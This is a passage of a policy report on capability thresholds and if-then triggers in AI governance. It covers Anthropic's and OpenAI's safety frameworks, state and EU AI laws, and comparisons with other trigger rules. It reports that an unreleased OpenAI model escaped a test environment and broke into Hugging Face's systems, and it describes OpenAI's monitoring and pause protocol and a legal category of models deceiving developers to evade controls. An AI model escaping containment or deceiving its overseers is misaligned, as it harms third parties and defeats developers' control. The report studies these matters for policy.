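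But the pressure arose because a pause would be costly and the company also judged its own models. As with the haulier who ran his own temperature sensor, having an outsider take the readings would have reduced the distortion without ending the pledge. Anthropic responds that no well-established organisation does this kind of review. Version 3.0 requires an outside review only when a Risk Report covers a highly capable model and the public version leaves out important information.

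### The replies to version 3.0

Critics complained that Anthropic had let people believe the pledge was binding. The record only partly supports them, because the published policy included escape clauses. The first version let the company loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency. From October 2024, a broader clause covered cases where a rival passed a threshold without equivalent safeguards. But Anthropic also described the whole policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy dangerous models without adequate protection. Karnofsky accepted that the company was responsible for the impression this gave.

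Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund, writing for GovAI, were at first rather negative about the change but became more positive as they studied it. If Anthropic had kept the pledge, it could have paused, which would have let rivals overtake it, or used the escape clause, which would have tempted it to claim that its models added little risk. They thought it better to drop the pledge openly than to keep one the company would probably not honour. They also welcomed Risk Reports that cover some models used only inside the company, since a model can be dangerous before its release.

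Their remaining objections are serious. Pausing would have required a sacrifice, so it would have shown that Anthropic believed its own warnings. Publishing a Risk Report in which it acknowledges high risk but defends the release won't have the same effect. Other companies may copy the weaker promise without publishing the new reports. If the problem really is that no company can act alone, Anthropic should be pushing harder for regulation than it has. It could also have made some easily kept commitments unconditionally, such as a minimum budget for its safety goals or a board vote before releasing its most capable models.

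These suggestions separate two parts of Anthropic's case. Competition explains why a company might refuse to promise a pause that could last years, but not why it should keep control of the tests, the thresholds and the decision about what to publish.

### Four more versions in five months

By July 2026, Anthropic had issued its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026). Changes to the policy strengthened outside oversight a little. Since version 3.2, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body set up to hold the company to its mission, can request an external review of a Risk Report and must approve the reviewers. Version 3.4 also states that Anthropic would strongly consider pausing even where the policy doesn't require it. However, Anthropic now promises to show the complete text of each Risk Report to at least 200 people instead of to all staff with ordinary clearance, so fewer employees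 are sure to see it.

Two thresholds also changed. In version 3.0, one of them covered models that could significantly help a well-supported team make weapons far deadlier than past catastrophes such as COVID-19. Version 3.3 lowered the required harm to the level of COVID-19, but required the model to be able to replace one of the few specialists such a team would otherwise have to recruit. The new test is more specific and may be harder to meet, because a model can help a specialist greatly without being able to replace one.

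The threshold for automated AI research has been even harder to settle.

| Version | What counts as reaching the threshold |
|---|---|
| 3.0, February 2026 | A model could compress two years of 2018–2024 AI progress into one |
| 3.1, April 2026 | The same idea, but explicitly about progress in AI abilities, not researchers' productivity |
| 3.4, July 2026 | Models could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at up to about five times the cost, or AI progress doubles in speed and automation is plausibly a large part of the reason |

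If a normal year multiplies the effective scale of AI training by 9, a year at double speed would multiply it by 9², or 81. Version 3.4 also clarifies that AI progress has to speed up overall, so Anthropic would not count the threshold as crossed if AI tools did much of the research but other obstacles kept the pace steady.

Anthropic writes that this threshold has "proven difficult to operationalize", and its repeated revisions support that. It kept revising the threshold even after crossing it no longer required a general pause, so fear of a pause can't fully explain the changes. A rule triggered when the rate of progress doubles leaves very little lead time. By then, a single year could bring as much change as the developer had expected in two, leaving less time to build safeguards. Anthropic can also act on a doubling it expects, but this helps only if its forecast is good. It has suggested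 adding earlier thresholds with lighter requirements, similar to the readiness step in other protocols.

### OpenAI's first Critical rating

On 7 August 2026 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra, a model still in development, had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) describes that level as the ability to find unknown flaws in secure systems, or to plan and carry out sophisticated attacks on well-protected targets, with little or no human guidance. OpenAI paused any work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements, which included isolated test environments, limited network access and better protection of the weights.

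OpenAI confirmed the rating on 1 September. Its *Path to Astra* (2026) attributes the decision to more evidence and further tests. According to *OpenAI prepares Astra with restricted access to advanced cyber capabilities*, the company used public and private benchmarks and expert assessments, and Astra scored 100 percent on a benchmark of writing software exploits. OpenAI released the model on 3 September as GPT-6 Astra, with stronger protections against harmful use. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) calls it the most capable model the company had broadly deployed.

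In cybersecurity, the move from "cannot rule out" to a definite rating took 25 days. In biology, Anthropic still had no clear answer nine months after it activated ASL-3. The difference is probably due partly to testing, since testers can let a model attack real software in a sealed environment but cannot let a novice build a real pathogen. The zone of ambiguity is therefore a weaker excuse in cybersecurity than in biology. Anthropic's policy has no cyber threshold to compare. Earlier versions listed cyber operations as a capability under assessment, but version 3.0 removed them.

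The rating led OpenAI to stop some work before it was certain and to put safeguards in place before the release. But this response was milder than the one OpenAI had first written down. The Carnegie Endowment paper records that under the 2023 framework, OpenAI could develop a model further only if it was rated High or below with safeguards in place, and release it only if that rating was Medium or below. Good safeguards could lower a model's rating. The 2025 version rates capability separately from safeguards, so OpenAI can release a Critical model if it judges that the safeguards reduce the risk enough.

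The result therefore depends on which safeguards count as enough. In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, ailabwatch called the 2025 version clearer than the old one but objected that it didn't specify how sure the company had to be that its safeguards worked. The Decoder reported that the framework also allows OpenAI to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk model without comparable protections, as long as overall risk doesn't rise.

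OpenAI planned to have government agencies and independent organisations test Astra before release, but it kept the rating and the release decision for itself. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) relayed a *Financial Times* report that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July and divided the work among other teams. OpenAI denied disbanding the team.

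### Pauses after a threshold and pauses after an incident

The Astra rating came soon after a security incident in July 2026, when another unreleased OpenAI model got out of a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. For different reasons, OpenAI paused several kinds of work that summer, including reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks. The table draws on OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026).

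| What OpenAI paused | Why | Did a written threshold lead to it? |
|---|---|---|
| Research runs in which frontier models could execute code or use tools with internet access | The July incident | No |
| Astra work that fell short of the new security requirements, from 7 August | Astra might be at the Critical level | Yes, as a precaution |
| Two weeks of reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release | The incident and the evidence about Astra | Partly |
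| Its largest planned reinforcement learning run, still on hold on 18 August | The same, and a wish for more evidence that the models behave as intended | Partly |

The Astra pause followed from the framework, which requires safeguards during development at the Critical level. The pause right after the incident was an emergency decision. The other two pauses are harder to classify because OpenAI cited both causes. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reported OpenAI's position that the new measures were not solely a response to the break-in. But OpenAI also wrote that it needed an approach that went beyond the current framework, which suggests that the framework alone would not have stopped those runs.

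OpenAI's framework appears to have failed in the case of the break-in. It was meant to give warning of models that could attack real systems, but a model did so before the company had rated any model Critical. The framework's main safeguards for a High model applied at release, but the break-in happened during testing. OpenAI's monitoring had a similar gap, because it concentrated on the uses the company considered riskiest and did not cover every run in which a model could use tools.

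OpenAI's new monitoring includes a more automatic if-then rule than anything in its framework. Programs scan a model's internal activity as it runs and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. If the investigators find that the model has probably crossed a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams. The teams are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The monitoring uses roughly 20 percent as much computing power as the models it monitors. That is a considerable amount, but OpenAI commits it continuously and in advance, so staff do not have to argue about it during an emergency.

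The security pauses also had a clear off-trigger. Amelia Glaese, OpenAI's vice president of research and safety, told reporters that work would stay stopped until it met the requirements, according to Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*. A fixed end date would have given teams less reason to finish the security work.

### From thresholds to safety cases

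In August OpenAI also announced that it would revise the framework. By 28 September it was still writing the new rules, but its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* gave an early version. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risks are acceptable. Regulators in aviation and nuclear power use them, but OpenAI doubts that AI developers can yet make theirs as rigorous. Anthropic had made a similar change in February, when it replaced its planned lists of safeguards for future models with a requirement for a "strong argument".

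An argument can cover abilities and failures that nobody foresaw when writing the rules, but it is harder for an outsider to check than a threshold. Someone also has to decide whether the argument is good enough, and both companies still mainly decide this themselves.

Under a capability threshold, training continues until a test result gives developers a reason to stop it. OpenAI's proposal would change that default by requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. If OpenAI adopts the rule as proposed, a run without that documentation would have to stop.

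## Thresholds in AI laws and in proposals to governments

OpenAI and Anthropic mostly decide for themselves whether a model has reached one of their capability thresholds. Since 2024 the European Union and three American states have also put thresholds for AI models into law. These legal thresholds are much simpler, based on how much computing went into a model and, in the states, how much its developer earns.

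| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training operations | Above 10²⁵ | Above 10²⁶ | Above 10²⁶ | Above 10²⁶ |
| Developer's yearly revenue, for the main duties | No threshold | Above $500 million | Above $500 million | Above $500 million |
| Who works out whether the law applies | Developer, who notifies the Commission | Developer | Developer | Developer |
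| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | Without undue delay | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Who can change the number | European Commission | Legislature, after yearly advice | Legislature, though a new office makes detailed rules | Legislature, after yearly advice |

The details for Illinois come from the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* as it stood before final passage. An operation is a single calculation, such as an addition, and 10²⁶ is a hundred million billion billion of them.

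### Why the laws count computing power

Lawmakers worry about dangerous abilities, but a developer can measure those only by testing a model, and the tests often give no clear answer. The developer can estimate the computing power needed to train the model before training starts. The California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* lists criteria the state must consider before it recommends a new definition, including whether developers can tell in advance that the law will cover them and whether outsiders can check. Computing power meets the first criterion well but the second less well, because outsiders usually have to estimate it.

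Training compute is also an imperfect guide to danger. If better methods halved the computing needed for a given ability every year, then after four years a model could do with about 6 × 10²⁴ operations what used to take 10²⁶, which would put it below every threshold in the table. Meanwhile, companies keep training larger models. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* reports that only a handful of models exceed 10²⁶ operations today, but analysts expect about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. If nobody updates the thresholds, the laws could miss a small dangerous model while covering hundreds of ordinary ones.

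*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) accepts that computing power can be a poor proxy for risk, but defends its use because it may be the only workable proxy until governments can evaluate models well. If a law requires only registration or reports, a company whose low-risk model is covered by mistake just does some unnecessary paperwork.

The revenue threshold leaves a different gap, because a start-up that had raised billions of dollars but had almost no revenue could use more than 10²⁶ operations to train a model and avoid California's main duties.

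### The EU's duties and the Commission's powers

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model, one that can do many kinds of task, carries "systemic risk" if training it took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks, and may argue that its model is an exception. Unless the Commission agrees, the developer must test the model, assess and reduce the risks, protect the model against theft and report serious incidents.

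The Commission can also add a model to this category if it falls below the threshold but has comparable abilities or impact. It can change the threshold through a delegated act, which takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council objects. This is much quicker than passing a new law.

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand information, evaluate a model and fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. If an evaluation raises serious and well-supported concerns about a systemic risk, the Commission can require the developer to reduce that risk. It can also restrict a model's sale or have the model withdrawn.

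Of the four laws, this one comes closest to tying a government response to evidence of what a model can do. But it lets the Commission act on that evidence without requiring it to, so the model stays on the market if officials do nothing. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) discusses the work of Anton Leicht, a critic who considers enforcement against the leading developers politically fragile.

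Schwab and her co-authors studied the EU and 19 other jurisdictions that have no frontier AI developer. Only 22 percent of the provisions they found were in binding law, and outside the EU none of the jurisdictions required developers to evaluate their models. Almost none of the public bodies that evaluate AI had the power to act on their findings. Prohibitions addressed uses of AI systems nearly four times as often as capabilities, so authorities usually have to wait for harm before they can act.

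### What the American states require

California's law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires any developer that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations to publish a short report with each new model. A large developer must also publish and follow a safety framework in which it sets its own capability thresholds and safeguards. If it doesn't, the state's Attorney General can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, according to Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*. A $1 million penalty is at most 0.2 percent of any large developer's yearly revenue.

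California has therefore given companies' own if-then commitments some legal force. Transformer had described three ways to enforce such commitments: leave them voluntary, make companies write and keep their own, or have the government write them. California chose the second, which Transformer also preferred. The weakness is that a company can still change its framework, even to raise a threshold that its next model is about to cross, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

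New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act in March 2026, and it takes effect in January 2027. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) reports that the act originally set a threshold of 10²⁶ operations and computing costs above $100 million, but now uses California's definition of a covered model. The legislature also dropped third-party audits. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), the state's Department of Financial Services gets broad power to make and enforce rules. This could let New York tighten some requirements without a new law.

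Illinois went further. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) reports that its law, signed in July 2026, requires large developers to have an independent audit every year. In the earlier text, audits begin in 2028, the developer and auditor may not have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's pay can't depend on the result. The county's weather firm worked on similar terms. But the auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the law, and doesn't have to decide whether a model is too dangerous to release.

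The three states' thresholds determine which companies have duties. None of the states has set a capability level at which it must restrict a model.

### What happens after an incident report

Incident reports could provide the evidence for a response, but the definition in California's SB 53 covers four kinds of incident and leaves out many events that would be useful as warnings.

- Someone gains access to a model's weights, or changes or steals them, and this causes death or injury.
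- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm. The act defines such a risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage.
- A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

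The OpenAI model's break-in at Hugging Face shows how narrow this reporting requirement is. Nobody is known to have been hurt, so on a plain reading the break-in would be reportable only if it fitted the fourth description, and lawyers could disagree about whether it did.

California's Office of Emergency Services must review each report it receives, and may then pass it to the legislature, the governor or the federal government. The act requires no further response to the incident, however serious. From 2027 the office must also publish an anonymized yearly summary, which could at least help lawmakers decide whether the definitions work.

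Reports of stolen model weights, for example, may come too late. If a thief copies a model in March and someone uses it to hurt people in October, the theft becomes a critical safety incident only in October. Gomez and Machado warn in *When should an AI incident trigger an international response* that a developer may never see the harm that follows a theft. They propose eight checks for deciding when to alert other countries.

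1. Was AI a cause of the incident?
2. Is the incident within scope? Military use, for example, is not.
3. Did it involve help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, stolen weights or a developer's loss of control? If so, escalate at once, before anyone confirms harm.
4. Is it part of a pattern of related events?
5. How severe is the harm, on a scale of five levels?
6. Do countries need to work together to stop it from spreading?
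7. Will irreversible harm reach beyond the country where it happened?
8. If it was a near miss, did it reveal a risk that other developers or countries share?

The third check avoids the weakness of the pandemic bonds, which could not pay out until hundreds of people had died. The fourth would catch harms that look minor individually, such as those from a large manipulation campaign, but only if somebody can see the pattern. When Gomez's team tested the checks on real incidents, they found state influence campaigns that had left no signal in any developer's systems and that only intelligence agencies and journalists had detected.

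The checks settle when to raise the alarm. Governments would still have to agree on what each of them must do when it sounds.

### The blueprint and the advice on thresholds

Bommasani, Arora and colleagues meant their 2024 blueprint to fill this kind of gap, but they left its details to later work. Casper and colleagues found the proposal's four milestones easy to agree with but too vague to use, because it was unclear what would count as reaching them. They also pointed out that other researchers had already published a detailed catalogue of AI risks, which was more or less what the first milestone required.

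*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) made more practical recommendations. Governor Gavin Newsom commissioned it in September 2024, the month he vetoed SB 1047. It advised lawmakers to decide what a policy should achieve before choosing a threshold for it. For instance, computing power may suit a rule about testing before release, while the number of users may better identify which companies should report everyday harms. The report also recommended having a way to update a threshold's value and to replace the indicator it uses if that indicator stops working.

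SB 53 follows this advice only partly. The Department of Technology must review the definitions by 1 January 2027 and every year after that, and it could recommend a different indicator. But only the legislature can adopt one, so an outdated threshold may stay in force until lawmakers replace it.

### Anthropic's proposal for stricter rules as models improve

Anthropic's *The Need for Transparency in Frontier AI* argued that detailed government standards would be counterproductive because methods for evaluating models become outdated within months. By June 2026 the company had decided that transparency was no longer enough, and it published a plan in which governments could start with light rules and make them stricter as models improve.

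Anthropic's plan (2026) would cover developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. The spending test would cover the rich start-up that California's law misses. An agency would review these criteria at least once a year. Anthropic suggests that a capability threshold may eventually be needed if dangerous models become cheaper to train.

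The plan also offers policymakers a way to connect evidence to a response.

1. The developer tests its models for four risks: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and automated AI research.
2. An independent evaluator examines the models and publishes a review of the developer's risk report.
3. An agency checks whether the developer's assessment or the evaluator's found a significant risk of catastrophe, even with the safeguards in place.
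4. If so, the agency may seek fines or a ban on releasing further models. In extreme cases it may restrict a model already in use.

The agency could also act if a developer skipped the evaluation or gave the evaluator too little time or access, but it could not act on its own opinion of the risk. This limit protects companies from arbitrary decisions and makes the evaluator's judgement decisive. Anthropic recognises that companies would look for lenient evaluators, and suggests that the government rate evaluators and assign the best ones at random in important cases. Using the developer's own assessment as a trigger is riskier, since it gives the company a reason to find that its models are safe. Karnofsky described the same pressure under Anthropic's old policy.

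This still falls short of an if-then protocol, because the agency may seek a remedy but doesn't have to. Anthropic also proposes that governments revisit their powers as models and evaluators improve, but it doesn't name the capability or the test result that should lead to the next step.

In June, Anthropic's plan looked unlikely to be adopted. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reported that the ideas went far beyond anything under serious consideration in Washington, and predicted that Anthropic would be accused of wanting strict rules to protect its own position. Quartz (2026) noted that President Trump's executive order asked developers only for voluntary access to models before release. Anthropic has a commercial interest in which rules governments choose, although the plan would also let an agency block Anthropic's own models.

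### Benefits and taxes tied to job losses

Anthropic also wants Congress and the states to overhaul unemployment insurance in case AI puts many people out of work. According to Digital Applied (2026), a business blog, Anthropic's economic proposals include different government responses for three scenarios, with unemployment at roughly 5 percent, roughly 10 percent and an unprecedented level. This resembles the tiered benefits in Senator Wyden's 2025 bill, but the blog presents the scenarios as a planning tool, so they are closer to a contingency plan than to a set of triggers.

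The unemployment rate may also hide job losses concentrated in a few occupations. If 800,000 office workers lost their jobs in a labour force of 160 million, the rate would rise by only half a percentage point. That could be enough to meet the Sahm rule, but it would bring the rate only slightly closer to 10 percent.

The cause of unemployment hardly matters for benefits, because someone replaced by software needs an income as much as someone laid off in a recession. It would matter a great deal for a tax on AI companies. If total unemployment triggered the tax, an oil shortage that put people out of work could raise the tax. Lawmakers would therefore need an indicator of job losses caused by AI, but employers who wanted to avoid the tax could give another reason for each dismissal.

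### How much evidence should a rule require?

These proposals differ partly on how much a government should know before it acts. Casper and his co-authors argue that a demand for strong evidence can delay rules until long after they are needed. A cancer doctor told Congress in 1965 that it should take no action on tobacco without "reasonably positive evidence", and in 1990 the physicist Fred Singer called climate science too uncertain to justify drastic action. Casper and his co-authors set these statements beside a 2024 letter in which members of Congress opposed SB 1047, and asked readers to guess which was which.

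The comparison shows that an industry can misuse a call for evidence, but it can't show that everyone who calls for evidence is misusing it. By 1965 researchers had linked smoking to many deaths, whereas nobody has yet recorded a catastrophe caused by an advanced AI model.

Their stronger argument is that if developers control most of the information, a government that waits for proof may wait a long time even when the danger is real. In 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened some of its users, and the company fixed the problem without publishing a report on the causes. Companies have legal reasons not to write down dangers, since the documents may later appear in court. Past success can also mislead. The space shuttle Challenger, for example, had flown nine times before it exploded in 1986.

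On the other side, Casper and colleagues quote Martin Casado, a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. He thinks governments should leave existing rules alone until they understand the marginal risk of AI, meaning the danger it adds to that of existing computer systems. If a terrorist could find the instructions a model gives by using a search engine, restricting the model would burden its users considerably and prevent very little harm. Narayanan and Kapoor, two Princeton researchers, add that there are no past cases to check estimates of the most extreme risks against.

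The two sides agree more than this suggests. The 2024 blueprint paper asked for a high standard of evidence only for "highly committal policy". Casper and colleagues agree that limited knowledge can be a good reason to postpone substantive rules, which restrict what developers may do with a model. They object to postponing process rules for this reason, because process rules, such as registration, risk assessments and incident reports, produce the missing evidence. In the report for California, Bommasani and colleagues also count simulations, adversarial tests and the history of other industries as evidence, so a government can act before people are hurt.

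### Where each side would put the trigger

The cost-loss rule shows why both can be right. Suppose a catastrophe would cost $10 billion. A reporting rule costs $1 million and would avoid a tenth of the loss, or $1 billion, by warning officials in time. It is worthwhile if the chance of the catastrophe is above 0.1 percent. A ban on the model costs $2 billion and would avoid the whole loss, so it is worthwhile only if the chance is above 20 percent.

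Now suppose attackers have a 3 percent chance of success with the model and a 2 percent chance without it. The marginal risk, which is the most either rule could prevent, is 1 percentage point. That is easily enough to justify the reports but far too little to justify the ban. The figures are invented, but they support a low trigger for process rules, such as an amount of computing, and a much higher trigger for a ban, based on how much risk the model adds.

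The low trigger also makes the high one workable, because without reports or outside tests, officials might never see the evidence that should lead to a ban.

A high trigger still has to leave enough time for the response. Suppose a dangerous ability, on some measure, doubles every six months. If legislators start work only when the trigger is reached and need 24 months, the trigger must be set at 2^(−24/6), or a sixteenth, of the harmful level. Few people who want strong evidence would accept a sign that early. If the law is already in place and an agency needs only two months to apply it, the trigger can be set at 2^(−2/6), or about 79 percent, of that level. People who want the most evidence before a costly restriction therefore have a good reason to write the rule early.

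## What the cases have in common and which lessons carry over to AI

Writing a rule early helps only if people carry it out when the evidence arrives. The table compares fourteen rules on that point.

| Rule | Indicator | Who measures it | Automaticity | Who can override it | What happened at the trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Extended Benefits | Insured and total unemployment rates | State and federal agencies | Automatic | Congress | Payments began but often ended too soon |
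| US deficit limits | Forecast deficit, later the cost of new laws | White House budget office | Automatic unless overridden | Congress | Congress cancelled most of the large cuts |
| Swiss debt brake | Expected revenue and trend output | Federal government | Automatic | Parliament for extraordinary spending, voters for the rule itself | Government mostly obeyed |
| EU deficit limit | Deficit as a share of GDP | European Commission | Decision needed at each step | Commission and Council | No fine by November 2026 |
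| Swiss heating-fuel levy | Emissions from heating fuels | Federal government | Automatic | Federal government | Levy rose four times |
| EU Market Stability Reserve | Unused allowances | European Commission | Automatic | Parliament and Council | Auctions shrank by formula |
| Thames Estuary plan | Sea level, Barrier closures and eight others | Environment Agency | Decision needed | Agency and ministers | Agency moved deadlines forward, main decision still to come |
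| Colorado River rules of 2007 | Projected level of Lake Mead | Bureau of Reclamation | Almost automatic | Federal government, usually with the states | Cuts followed but were too small |
| Flood aid in Bangladesh, 2020 | River forecasts | European and Bangladeshi forecasters | Automatic once approved | UN agencies, between the two stages | Cash arrived a week before the peak on average |
| Jamaica's catastrophe bond | A storm's path and air pressure | Outside forecasters | Automatic | Nobody | Nothing for Beryl, full payment for Melissa |
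| Pandemic bonds | Cases, deaths, spread and growth | Health authorities | Automatic | Nobody | Nothing for Ebola, late payment for COVID-19 |
| Anthropic's policy | A model's abilities in tests | Anthropic | Decision needed | Anthropic | Safeguards in 2025, pledge to pause dropped in 2026 |
| OpenAI's framework | A model's abilities in tests | OpenAI | Decision needed | OpenAI | Safeguards, and a partial pause for Astra |
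| EU and US state AI laws | Training compute, and revenue in the states | Developers | Automatic duties, optional restrictions | Legislatures, or the Commission in the EU | Developers must report and publish |

The rules that worked most smoothly pay out money already set aside, while those that worked worst take money or freedom from the people who can cancel them. An AI developer's promise to pause is the second kind of rule, because it restricts the developer, who can also cancel it. Comparing the fourteen rules can't establish how much any one feature contributes, because they differ in too many ways, but it can reveal whether a proposed lesson has obvious counterexamples.

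### Independent measurement

Independent measurement matters most when a reading takes judgement and the people who make it would also bear the burden of the response, as is the case with AI capability thresholds. Neither Jamaica's government nor the bond's investors can make a hurricane look stronger or weaker to change the payout. The Swiss government does estimate its own trend output, but it has still mostly kept to the debt brake, partly because anyone with the GDP figures can repeat the calculation. The pandemic bonds paid late even though neither the World Bank nor the investors counted the cases.

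Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy sets a threshold at a doubling in the speed of AI progress, where automation is plausibly a large part of the cause. In the autumn of 2026 Anthropic let METR, a Californian nonprofit that tests AI models, check one of its measurements. METR spent about 11 weeks studying internal data and interviewing staff. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports METR's estimate that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI. A factor of 2 is well inside that interval, so the estimate can't settle whether Anthropic has crossed its threshold.

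According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the public version of Anthropic's August risk report put the speed-up at less than a factor of 2, while the private version called a higher factor plausible. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that Anthropic's mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra of METR, quoted by thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thought Anthropic's threshold for dramatic acceleration had apparently "already been crossed".

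METR also judged that the public report understated the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. This is good evidence for outside measurement, but Anthropic still controlled what the public could see. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, explained in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster. Forecasters have no such reasons to keep a hurricane's air pressure secret. A regulator could see the full evidence in confidence, though the public would then have to trust the regulator.

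### A response that is ready and paid for

Flood aid in Bangladesh came quickly because the UN had already approved the money, whereas the Thames plan still has no date for funding a new barrier. In the main counterexample, the Colorado River, the states could carry out the 2007 cuts because they had kept them small, but the lakes kept falling. Negotiators who insist on a feasible response may agree on one that is too weak.

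AI developers knew roughly how to build classifiers against jailbreaks, so staff and money were enough to get them built. Nobody yet knows how to protect a model's weights from the most capable states, and funding doesn't guarantee that anyone will work it out in time. Until someone does, the only response a developer can be sure of carrying out is to stop training or keep the model off the market.

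Pausing requires no new technology, but it costs revenue for as long as it lasts. A company that intends to keep a promise to pause would have to arrange its finances beforehand and tell its investors. This matters more for a company with public shareholders, and Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public in November 2026.

### Who holds the override

The records of Congress and Switzerland suggest that a rule lasts longer when the politicians it binds can't cancel it alone. But giving someone else the power to override it achieves little if that person has the same interests. EU ministers can't vote on their own country's deficit, yet they have excused other countries' deficits because their own country may be judged next.

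A government agency that can waive AI safeguards could have this problem. Politicians who want their country to lead in AI may be less willing than the companies to hold a model back. When Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown in September 2026, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, according to The Indian Express, but President Trump disagreed. The agency would therefore need some independence from both ministers and companies.

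A sensible rule would keep an override for correcting mistakes but require whoever uses it to publish the reason. Malawi got its drought payment only because the insurer could reopen a result that its model had got wrong, and AI tests are newer and probably contain more mistakes.

### Off-triggers and review dates

OpenAI's security pause on Astra had a better off-trigger than Extended Benefits or the pandemic programmes, because staff could end the pause by fixing the problem. One promise in Anthropic's version 3.0, by contrast, allows a delay to end because a rival has caught up.

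Reviews have to be more frequent for AI than for rivers or budgets. METR tracks progress by a model's time horizon, which is how long a human expert needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. METR (2026) estimated in January that the time horizon had doubled every 131 days since 2023. At that rate, it grows about sevenfold between the yearly reviews that California requires and about 48-fold over the two years covered by the new Colorado River guidelines.

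A rule should also stay in force until someone replaces it, which the Colorado River guidelines of 2007 did not.

### Thresholds that follow changing conditions

Fixed thresholds can become outdated, as they did on the Colorado River, but moving thresholds can also fail, as when those for Extended Benefits adjust to a long slump as if it were normal. A threshold should change when the same reading comes to mean something different, but not merely because the harm has lasted a long time.

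AI developers could repeat the Extended Benefits mistake if they judge a model only by how much danger it adds beyond that of models already on the market. Each release might add a little danger and then become part of the baseline for the next one. No single release would look dangerous, even if the total increase was large. Developers could avoid this by measuring from a fixed baseline, such as what people could do with a search engine in 2023.

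The tests also change. When METR revised its set of tasks in January 2026, its estimate for GPT-5 rose from 138 to 214 minutes, although the model was the same. GPT-5 would have been below a three-hour threshold on the old tasks and above it on the new ones. The drafters of a rule with such a threshold would have to name the version of the test, just as the drafters of a recession rule have to specify the rounding.

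### Binding all competitors at once

The EU's carbon market covers all the large emitters in an industry, so a European factory can't undercut its neighbour by ignoring the cap. On the Colorado River, the Upper Basin states refused mandatory cuts, and the states downstream were less willing to accept their own. But Switzerland taxed its heating fuels without waiting for other countries, and Anthropic and OpenAI each added safeguards that no law required.

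Anthropic built its classifiers without waiting for other developers but would not promise to pause alone, mostly because pausing would put it at a greater disadvantage. A rule therefore needs to bind every developer only if the response it requires would let rivals get ahead, which is likely at the higher thresholds. Such a rule is easier to apply because few companies can train the most advanced models and existing laws already identify them. But some of these companies are in countries that may not join, and a developer can train a model in secret more easily than a factory can hide its smoke.

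### How early an AI trigger has to be

For an indicator that grows by doubling, the lead-time formula sets the trigger at 2^(−T/d) of the harmful level, where T is the response time and d is the doubling time. Several groups have published doubling times for the length of task that AI can complete. They include the UK government's AI Security Institute, in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, and Lyptus Research, a safety research firm whose study is described in The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*.

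Developers rarely publish how long a safeguard takes to build, so the calculation assumes one year, including the time to test the model and make a decision. Results for six months and two years are included for comparison. Each percentage is the required trigger level as a share of the harmful level.

| Published doubling time | 6 months to respond | 1 year | 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR, software, since 2019: 196.5 days | 53% | 28% | 8% |
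| METR, software, since 2023: 130.8 days | 38% | 14% | 2% |
| METR, software, since 2024: 88.6 days | 24% | 6% | 0.3% |
| Lyptus, cyber, since 2024: 5.7 months | 48% | 23% | 5% |
| AISI, cyber, estimated in November 2025: 8 months | 59% | 35% | 13% |
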